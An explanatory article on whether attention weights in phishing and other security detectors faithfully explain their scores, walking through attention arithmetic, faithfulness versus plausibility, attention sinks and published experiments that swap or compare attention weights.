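# Attention weights as explanations of a detector's decisions

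## Detectors, attention weights and faithful explanations

A detector is a machine-learning model that scores each item it receives and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Security teams use detectors to find phishing emails, malicious files, faulty code and other harmful items among a much larger number of harmless ones. An analyst who opens a flagged email often sees some of its words highlighted, for example *verify your account* in dark red and the rest in pale pink. The analyst then has to decide whether those words caused the flag or only look like a plausible reason for it. If the score came from something else, such as the layout of the footer, the highlighting could lead the analyst to confirm a false alarm.

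In many detectors the highlights come from attention weights. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one position's information gets when a model combines information from several positions in a text. According to *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), people began to use these weights as explanations because the weights link the input to the rest of the network and training adjusts them to suit the task. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to make them explanations. Some detector builders, such as Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, still count better interpretability among the benefits of adding attention to their detectors.

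### From an email to a flag

That phishing detector is small enough to follow from end to end. It turns the words of an email into vectors (lists of numbers), runs them through a network that processes the sequence forwards and backwards, applies attention, and reduces the result to a single number z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z into a score between 0 and 1, which the designers treat as the probability that the email is phishing. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88, and a z of −2 gives about 0.12.

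Somebody has to choose the threshold score above which a detector flags an item. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. A harmless item that the detector flags is a false alarm (or "false positive"), and a harmful item that it lets through is a miss (or "false negative"). Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms and increases misses.

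Four emails in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) show the trade-off. The detector labels each email "phishing" or "legitimate" and gives a confidence in that label, so a confidence of 0.71 in "legitimate" means a phishing score of 0.29.

| Email | Truth | Phishing score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed payment, reply with card digits within 50 minutes | phishing | 0.99 | correct flag |
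| Sign-in from an unknown device, check it in the official app | harmless | 0.59 | false alarm |
| "Minor issue" with a subscription, see the attached document | phishing | 0.29 | miss |
| Thanks for the conversation, update by Monday | harmless | 0.01 | correct pass |

A threshold of 0.6 removes the false alarm but still misses the subscription email. A threshold of 0.25 catches that email but leaves the false alarm. No threshold classifies all four emails correctly, because one of the phishing emails scores below one of the harmless ones.

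AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a detector avoids that kind of mix-up. As Google's *Classification* explains, it is the chance that the model scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four emails make four pairs of one harmful and one harmless email, and the detector ranks three of those pairs correctly, which gives 0.75. (Sajad picked the emails to illustrate errors as well as successes, so that figure is arithmetic practice and no verdict on the detector.)

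AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and it does not measure how many false alarms the analyst will get, which depends heavily on how rare the threat is. Suppose that 100 of a million emails (0.01%) are harmful and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The analyst then gets about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real cases, so most of the highlights they see will be on harmless emails.

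### How attention produces its weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the form of attention that Eskandarian and colleagues also use. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. It multiplies each vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It uses the queries and keys only to compute the attention weights, and the values contain the information that it then mixes.

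To update one position, the model takes that position's query and computes its dot product with the key of every position: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each dot product is a raw measure of how well that query and key match. The model divides these numbers by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Finally it multiplies each value by its share and adds them together. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

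Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The division reduces the large dot products that long vectors tend to produce. When its inputs are very large, the softmax barely responds to small changes in them, which slows learning.

Suppose a text is *verify your account*, and the scaled dot products for the query at *account* are 2 for *verify*, 1 for *your* and 0 for *account*. The softmax raises e to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector at *account* is 0.67 times the value vector of *verify*, plus 0.24 times that of *your*, plus 0.09 times its own.

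The attention weights add up to 1 whatever the text contains. Even in an email about lunch, some words will have larger weights than others.

In each layer, a transformer runs this calculation in several parallel units called attention heads, each with its own matrices and so its own weights. The original transformer has eight heads per layer. The model joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Eskandarian and colleagues, whose detector has four heads, illustrate how heads can differ with the sentence *Please confirm your password to avoid account suspension*, where one head might put its weight on *confirm your password* and another on *avoid account suspension*.

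A transformer stacks layers, and the original one has six in the part that processes the input. Besides attention, each layer contains a small network that transforms every position separately, and the model adds the input of each of these two steps to its output. So from the second layer on, the vector at *account* already contains information from elsewhere in the email. In the part of the transformer that generates text, a mask sets every weight on a later position to zero, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

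### From weights to a heatmap

The weights of one head form a grid with a row and a column for every token. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) explain that in such a grid for a phishing email, a bright square marks a large weight, the row shows the token being updated, and the column shows the token it draws on. In the formula, this means the column token's value gets a large share in the row token's new vector. Their label "Layer 6, Head 5" means the fifth head in the sixth layer.

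Sajad cuts emails off at 256 tokens, and an email of that length gives a grid of 65,536 weights for each head. The six layers of eight heads in the original transformer would give more than three million weights for one email. A display that shows an analyst a single colour per word has to reduce all these weights to one value per word, and its designer had to choose how.

Displaying attention weights requires choosing a layer and deciding whether to show a single head or an average over several. The choice between one head and an average can change which word has the highest weight. Suppose one head gives *password* a weight of 0.60 and *suspension* 0.05, while a second head gives them 0.04 and 0.70. In the first head alone, *password* has the higher weight. In the average, *suspension* does, with about 0.38 against 0.32 for *password*, and the display hides how differently the two heads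 weight these words.

The builder of a heatmap must also choose which row of the attention matrix to show. Sajad's detector computes its verdict from the last layer's vector at a special marker in front of the text, so the marker's row in that layer is an obvious choice. Averaging over all rows is another option, and it gives a different picture. The builder also has to decide how to combine the pieces of a word that the model has split up, and how large a weight must be before it gets a strong colour. The finished heatmap doesn't show any of these settings.

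Readers also can't tell from the colours whether they come from attention, because other methods can produce the same red and pink highlights in an email. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists attention weights as one of several sources of highlights. Other methods delete or mask words and measure the change in the output, or calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector.

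### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, give a simple example of an unfaithful explanation, a heatmap that highlights parts of an image the model did not use. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as holding regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

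For plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate component writes a justification after the model has made its prediction. People train that component on explanations written by humans, so it learns to produce what humans accept as a good reason, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the calculation behind the prediction. (Some phishing detectors write out reasons themselves, which raises the same worry.)

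Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Bibal and colleagues remark that if readability did not count, the most faithful explanation would be the model itself. A printout of every parameter and multiplication would be complete, but no analyst could use it. In a more ordinary case, if a detector relied on commas, a heatmap that highlighted them would be faithful, but most analysts would assume the display was broken.

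Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who relies on such an explanation when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) add in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that these explanations can lead users to over-trust a model with hidden biases.

An analyst's approval is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Better decisions are not evidence either. The two imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this heatmap, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would never reflect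 how the model reached its answer. Sun accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third property alongside the other two.

Any heatmap is also limited in what it can get right, because it gives each word a separate score. Jacovi and Goldberg note that reading a heatmap as a faithful explanation assumes that words contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It fits phishing poorly. *Password* is harmless in a security newsletter, and *click the link below* is harmless in a shop's receipt, but the two together in a message from a stranger are suspicious. Sun describes some methods that score pairs of words for this reason.

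Strict faithfulness is probably impossible, since every explanation other than the model itself leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or even particular inputs. A heatmap could be a decent guide to one detector's scores on short emails but a poor guide to another detector's scores on long files.

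### Three questions about one flag

An analyst looking at highlighted words may want to know which inputs mattered to the score, what steps the detector took to reach it, or whether the flag was correct. The harmless sign-in alert that Sajad's detector flagged at 0.59 helps to distinguish these questions.

Asking which inputs mattered means asking how the score would change if the email were different. Sajad answers this with LIME, which masks words in many copies of the email, records the scores and fits a simple model to them. According to LIME, *your*, *security* and *secure* pushed the score up, while *official* and *activity* pushed it down. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them cannot show that *official* and *activity* lowered the score. Neither method explains the flag itself, because the flag also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the same email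 with the same attention weights would not have been flagged.

Even a perfect list of influential words would not show how the detector reached its decision. The detector might have added up many small contributions, or matched the whole email to a general pattern of account warnings. Looking inside the network does not automatically show which it did. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may not use the information it encodes, so a researcher who finds an attention head with large weights on threats of suspension still has to show that the score depends on that head.

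Whether the flag was correct depends on whether the real company sent the alert, which is a fact outside the detector. A faithful explanation of the false alarm would show how the detector went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that explanations must work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones.

A detector can also flag an email correctly for a bad reason. Models readily learn shortcuts, which are features that go with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the threat. In the pool of real emails that Eskandarian and colleagues gathered, about 98% of the harmless emails come from a single company, Enron, and none of the phishing emails do. A detector trained on such a pool could do well by giving high scores to anything unlike Enron's correspondence. It would correctly flag a genuine phishing email, and red highlights on *verify your account* would look convincing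 even if those words contributed little to the score.

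## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

The token with the darkest highlight in an email can contribute almost nothing to the email's score. A detector small enough to work out by hand shows how. It has one layer, one attention head and a threshold of 0.5, and its input is four tokens: *invoice*, *attached*, *urgent* and a full stop. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is one number instead of a vector, and the score is the weighted sum of the values, with no sigmoid.

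| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *invoice* | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.2000 | 26.6% |
| *attached* | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.0750 | −10.0% |
| *urgent* | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.6000 | 79.7% |
| full stop | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 3.7% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7525 | 100% |

The score of 0.7525 is above the threshold, so the detector flags the email. A heatmap of the weights would give the full stop the strongest colour because its weight is 0.55, yet it supplies under 4% of the score. *Urgent* has a weight of only 0.20 and supplies about 80% of the score.

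### Weight times value

What a token adds to the sum is its weight multiplied by its value, and a heatmap of weights shows only the first of these. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote this out for a real transformer. The output of a head at position i is

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight on token j, and f(x_j) is that token's value vector after the head's part of the learned output matrix. Since f(x_j) is a vector, they measure its size by its norm, which is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of α_ij f(x_j) then says how large a vector token j adds to the output.

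They applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018 with 144 attention heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to commas, full stops and the markers that it inserts around passages. The vectors of these tokens were short, so their contributions were generally small. For the marker that separates two passages, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 (−1 would mean that the largest weights always go with the shortest vectors). It was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. The full stop in the example therefore exaggerates a pattern that does occur in BERT. Weights are less misleading when an analyst compares two ordinary words, though even there the norms vary.

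Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms on German-to-English translation, using sentences in which people had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the largest weighted norm gave 25.0%. These error rates measure agreement with human judgement, so they are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, and the better reason to include the values is that they are part of the formula.

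### The missing sign

*Attached* has a larger weight than *invoice*, so a heatmap would colour it more strongly. But its value is negative, so it lowered the score by 0.075, and an analyst who read the highlight as a reason for the flag would be wrong. Softmax produces only positive weights, so whether a token raises or lowers the score depends on its value.

Like an attention weight, a vector's norm is never negative, so it can't show which of the two verdicts the vector supports. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the detector. Recovering the sign requires comparing the vector with the direction that separates the two verdicts.

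Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, did this for the heads of a real prompt-injection detector. (Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, meant to make it act against its user's task.) They subtracted the vector that the detector's final step uses for "benign" from the one it uses for "injection", then computed the dot product of the result with each head's output. A positive number means that the head pushed the detector towards flagging the input. They then scaled these numbers by how much each head and layer contributed overall.

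Across 30,000 prompts, some heads pushed towards "injection" and others towards "benign", and the same head could push in different directions on different prompts. Among harmless prompts that the detector classified correctly, the seventh head of the last layer had the strongest average push in both directions. Its average was 0.06 on the prompts where it pushed towards "injection" and −0.04 on those where it pushed towards "benign". In false alarms, its average push towards "injection" was 0.13. A heatmap of this head's weights would use the same colours in all these cases.

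The numbers are approximate for early layers, since later layers can transform an early head's output before it reaches the final step. Bouger and colleagues name this as their main limitation, though it matters less for heads in the last layer. They also scored whole heads rather than words, so an analyst would still need the individual values to know which way each word in a prompt pushed the decision.

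### Different weights, same score

If the example detector put a weight of 0.36 on *invoice*, 0.64 on the full stop and 0 on the other two words, the score would be 0.36 × 2.0 + 0.64 × 0.05, or about 0.752. A slightly larger weight on *invoice* would raise it to the original score. *Urgent*, which supplied most of that score, would then contribute nothing. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but it can come arbitrarily close.

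*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the attention weights in any head can change without changing the head's output, if the input is long enough. Let a be one row of attention weights, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed values of the tokens, so that the head's output is aT. Adding a change ã to the weights leaves the output the same if ãT = 0. The entries of ã must also add up to 0, so that the new weights still add up to 1, and no weight may become negative.

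For a text of n tokens, the weight vector ã has n unknown entries. Keeping the output the same imposes at most d independent equations, where d is the length of each value vector, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds one more. So if n is greater than d + 1, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive, and there are infinitely many such steps.

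In the example, n is 4 and d is 1, which leaves two directions. In BERT, d is 64, so the proof applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. Sajad's phishing detector has a limit of 256 tokens per email. If its values also have length 64, an email at that limit would leave at least 191 directions for each row of each head.

There is an exception when nearly all the weight is on one token. The other weights are then close to 0 and can hardly decrease, so the possible changes to the weights may be tiny. For shorter texts, only one set of weights produces a given output, provided the tokens' values differ enough. If two tokens have equal values, moving weight between them leaves the output unchanged, however short the text is.

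How much this proof matters for explanation is disputed. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that it ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. The length of the key vectors limits which grids of weights the head can produce. They used the proof's method to construct 1,000 alternative grids for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. None of these grids could have come from a head with keys of length 64. This is good reason to think the proof counts too many alternatives, although the random sampling could have missed feasible ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than people had thought but still not reliably unique.

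There is also the point that the detector did compute one particular set of weights for this email. The proof doesn't make those weights unreal. It undermines the claim that the score would have been different if the weights had been different, which is what someone usually means by saying that attention to *urgent* caused the flag. (Experiments that swap the weights in trained models test this claim directly.)

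Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and call what remains "effective attention". In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and resembles it less as texts get longer. The large weights on the separating marker in the middle layers disappear, which fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

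The four tokens in the example, in the order of the table, have effective attention of 0.114, −0.028, 0.170 and 0.003. It is highest for *urgent* and negative for *attached*. But when each value is a single number, effective attention is only a rescaled copy of the values, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, accept that weights are not unique for inputs longer than d + 1, but reject the conclusion that they cannot explain anything. They propose a different projection, which also gives a single result for each output and whose entries add up to 1, like ordinary weights. In the example it gives 0.21, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.30. The largest share goes to *attached*, the one word that lowered the score, so making the weights unique does not make them a measure of influence.

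### Positions that mix several words

So far we have assumed that each position contains only its own word, which is true in a transformer only before the first layer. After that, a weight on the full stop is a weight on all the information its position has collected, including information from other words.

Suppose an earlier layer had turned the full stop's position into a mixture of 40% *urgent* and 60% full stop. Its value would be 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 1.23, and with the same weight of 0.55 it would contribute about 0.68 to the score. Multiplying weight by value would rank the full stop first, even though 0.66 of that 0.68 would come from *urgent* through the earlier layer.

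Brunner and colleagues measured how strong this mixing is in BERT. For 408 pairs of sentences, they calculated how sensitive the vector at each position is to small changes in every input token, and expressed each token's sensitivity as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own in about 30% of cases.

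However, a learned linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest input token in the same text, still recovered the original token for 93% of positions in the last layer. It is therefore reasonable to identify a position by its original word, but that label is a poor measure of how much of the information there came from the word. Later work tries to correct for the mixing by following attention back through the layers.

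Detectors without a transformer can have the same problem. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied classifiers that process the text in both directions with a recurrent network and then apply a single attention layer. Each position has therefore received information from the entire text before attention is applied. The phishing detector of Eskandarian and colleagues uses the same order of steps. Tutek and Šnajder added training objectives that keep each position's vector close to its own word, for example by penalizing the distance between the two, and report that this made the weights more faithful. A detector builder who wants to show attention to analysts could do the same with fairly little extra work, but would have to decide to do so before training.

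### Attention sinks

Large attention weights on uninformative tokens are very common. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and the full stop that receives 55% of the detector's attention is an example. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Sinks are mostly inserted markers and punctuation in BERT and its relatives, mostly the first token in models that generate text, and patches of background in image models.

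A widely discussed explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to a token with a tiny value, where it adds little to the head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this by training models with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. They also found that in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. The figure was still 91% with random tokens as input, so these weights depend little on the content of the text.

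Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this helps a model because repeated mixing makes the vectors at different positions too similar, and a sink lets a head leave them nearly unchanged. When they changed one word in the input to Google's Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the other positions if the marker at the start of the text was missing. In a typical prompt, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on that marker. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is likely to cover every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in one family of models, and notes that other models have sinks without those components.

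A sink can still affect the score by taking weight away from other tokens. If the value of the full stop in the example were set to 0, the score would barely change, from 0.7525 to 0.725. If the full stop instead received no attention and the other three words shared its weight in their existing proportions, the score would more than double, to 0.725 / 0.45, or about 1.61. The full stop's influence could mean either of these changes, depending on the question, and the same ambiguity arises in tests that delete words.

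Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found this pattern in trained image models. For one type of sink, with values less than a fifth of the usual length, setting the value to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to it disrupted the model's later vectors. They also found a second type, whose values have ordinary length and which sends the same content to many positions at once. Zeroing those values did matter. In a grid of weights both types appear as the same bright vertical stripe, so only the values can tell an analyst whether a sink is idle or busy. How common each type is in text detectors remains to be measured. (Short values are not always empty, either: *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that they contain structure, and that adding information to them improved performance.)

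Hiding the first token from a heatmap would remove the most obvious sink but not all of them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens, usually uninformative too, that appear more than a thousand positions into a text, behave normally up to a model's 22nd layer and then become sinks. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) found that raising the attention on punctuation and words like *the* and *of* by 16–24% had no effect or mixed effects on small language models' predictions.

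### Simple models in which weights track influence

Ranking tokens by weight also ranks them by contribution if all the values are about equal, or if larger weights go with larger values. In the first case, however, the weights barely affect the score. If all four values in the example were 1, each token's contribution would equal its weight, but the score would be 1 whatever the weights were.

The second case can arise in a one-layer classifier when a few tokens contain the signal and the rest are noise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) studies such a classifier. The classifier computes each token's weight from the dot product of the token's vector with a learned query, averages the token vectors using these weights, and takes the dot product of the average with a second learned vector to get the output. As training turns the query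 towards the signal, the weights on the tokens that contain it rise. If the second vector also points towards the signal, those tokens also have the largest values, and a heatmap would highlight the right words. In the four-token detector, *urgent* would have a large weight and the full stop a small one.

Weights are also informative when one token has nearly all the weight, because the output is then almost exactly that token's value. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training pushes softmax attention toward this concentration. In its test, each input token alone was enough to identify the right label, yet changing a single token could easily flip the prediction of a classifier with one layer and one head. The effect gradually vanished with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrate on different tokens.

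Attention weights can be a poor guide even in a model with a single layer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for what different explanation methods would show for a one-layer classifier with several heads. Methods that use gradients or mask words, such as the LIME method that Sajad used, gave more insight into the classifier's predictions than the weights did.

In large language models, averaging attention weights over heads has proved unreliable as a measure of influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns how much each head should count from measurements of how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. The resulting estimates match those of methods that need many removals for every new text. A large model's attention weights therefore contain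 information about influence, but extracting it required measuring influence first.

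## Experiments that compare or swap attention weights

Before 2019, many papers presented attention weights as explanations, but hardly anyone had tested whether they were. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposed two properties the weights should have if they explain a model's output. Words with large weights should also rank as important on other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the output.

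They mainly tested a recurrent classifier, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model computes its output from that average. For comparison, they also tested an averaging model with the same attention layer, which processes each word separately, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. The tasks were question answering, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and seven two-way text classifications on material such as film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects and hospital notes.

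### Comparing weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. A word's gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word's input. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed. A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when a word is deleted.

They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings of the same words. Tau is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, and a tau of 0.65 means that they agree on 82.5%.

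The table gives the mean tau between attention weights and each measure. Where the two classes of a task differ, it gives both means.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| Single sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.34 and 0.33 |
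| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.05 and 0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.47 and 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44 and 0.38 |
| Hospital notes, acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 and 0.44 |

In the recurrent model, the weights agree only modestly with either measure, and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the recurrent network mixes information from many words into each position before the attention layer computes its weights.

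Another possible cause is noise. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and if their order is arbitrary, they bring tau closer to 0 even when two rankings agree on the important words. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that the averaging model was subject to the same noise and scored much higher. Gradients and leave-one-out scores also agreed with each other better than the weights agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

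### Swapping the weights

Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. On many texts this change was tiny, even when one word originally had a very large weight.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in text classification. One negative film review contains the phrase *what a waste of time*. The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, with a large weight on *waste*. The search found weights that emphasised *was* instead, and the score was still 0.01. An analyst shown a heatmap of these weights would have drawn a different conclusion about why the review got that score. Shuffling the review's original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

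To measure how far the new weights were from the old ones they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that have no words in common. For a significant share of texts the search came close to that maximum. (The earlier mathematics explains why this is possible: a long text gives many sets of weights the same weighted sum.)

The diabetes task, the one most like threat detection, was an exception. A few words in a hospital note are strong evidence of diabetes, and most notes contain none of them. Changing the weights usually changed the prediction when the model had predicted diabetes, but very different weights gave the same output when it had predicted no diabetes. Tutek and Šnajder later found that the model's F1 score on this task fell to 0 whenever they shuffled or equalised the weights. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls with misses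 and false alarms.) A malware or phishing detector that relies on a few telling words could behave the same way, with weights that matter for the items it flags but are nearly arbitrary for the items it passes.

### Objections to the swaps

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from swapping attention weights.

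"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that one valid explanation does not exclude others, and that attention provides "*an* explanation, not *the* explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. If an email contains two phrases that would each justify a flag, a heatmap that highlights either one could fairly explain the decision. Jain and Wallace anticipated this argument and replied that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

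Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that the altered weights do not come from any trained model. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single model could produce all these alternatives, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not accept them as equally faithful explanations.

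This objection is strong against treating the swapped heatmap as a rival explanation, but weaker against using the swap to test cause and effect. Saying that the review scored 0.01 because of the weight on *waste* implies that the score would have been different without that weight. For this review it would not have been, which undermines the claim even if *was* is not the true reason for the score.

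Grimsley and colleagues (2020) reject any causal reading of attention weights. As Bibal and colleagues summarise their argument, the weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network.

### Four tests of whether the weights matter

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent classifiers on six of the same tasks.

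They first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by retraining each one with equal weights on every word and comparing its F1 score with that of the ordinary model. On the two news tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01 (from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups), so they excluded both from the remaining tests. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, and training puts little pressure on a model that barely needs its attention layer to learn informative weights. That can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because attention was just as dispensable on the other news task, where the correlation with gradients was about 0.4.

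Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For notes without diabetes they varied a lot even without an adversary, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights there less impressive. But in slides on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that weights which vary between trained models with similar predictions might be bad for explanation. If retraining a detector on the same data changes the highlights but not the verdicts, the highlights depend partly on chance.

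The third test imposed the trained recurrent model's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark important words, they should help this model too. The table compares them with equal weights, weights that the simpler model learned itself, and weights from an adversary (explained below). The top two rows give the recurrent model's results. All numbers are F1 scores.

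| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
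| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights outperformed both equal weights and the simple model's own weights on all four tasks. On the diabetes task, they raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. So the weights are far from arbitrary and pick out words that help predict the label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode a measure of importance that does not depend on the model. But a faithful explanation has to depend on the model, because it describes how that model reached its output, so this result does not establish that the weights are faithful. Weights that help a different model show which words are useful evidence in general, and the original model may have used those words differently.

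In the last test, they trained an adversary, a second model that had to reproduce the first one's scores with weights as different as possible. This addressed their own objection that nobody had trained a model with the alternative weights. The adversary succeeded to a considerable degree. On IMDB, its weights diverged from the original ones by 0.405 on average, while its scores differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 was 0.906. On SST, the divergence reached 0.514 with little change in the scores. The weights were hardest to change for positive diabetes predictions, which matches the results of the swaps.

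Trained adversaries moved the weights less than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had. For a review containing *brilliant and moving performances*, the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. The simple model also performed poorly with the adversary's weights, except on the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training finds something meaningful that adversarial training loses. But they grant that anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights should be cautious, because such adversaries exist.

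### Models trained to show misleading weights

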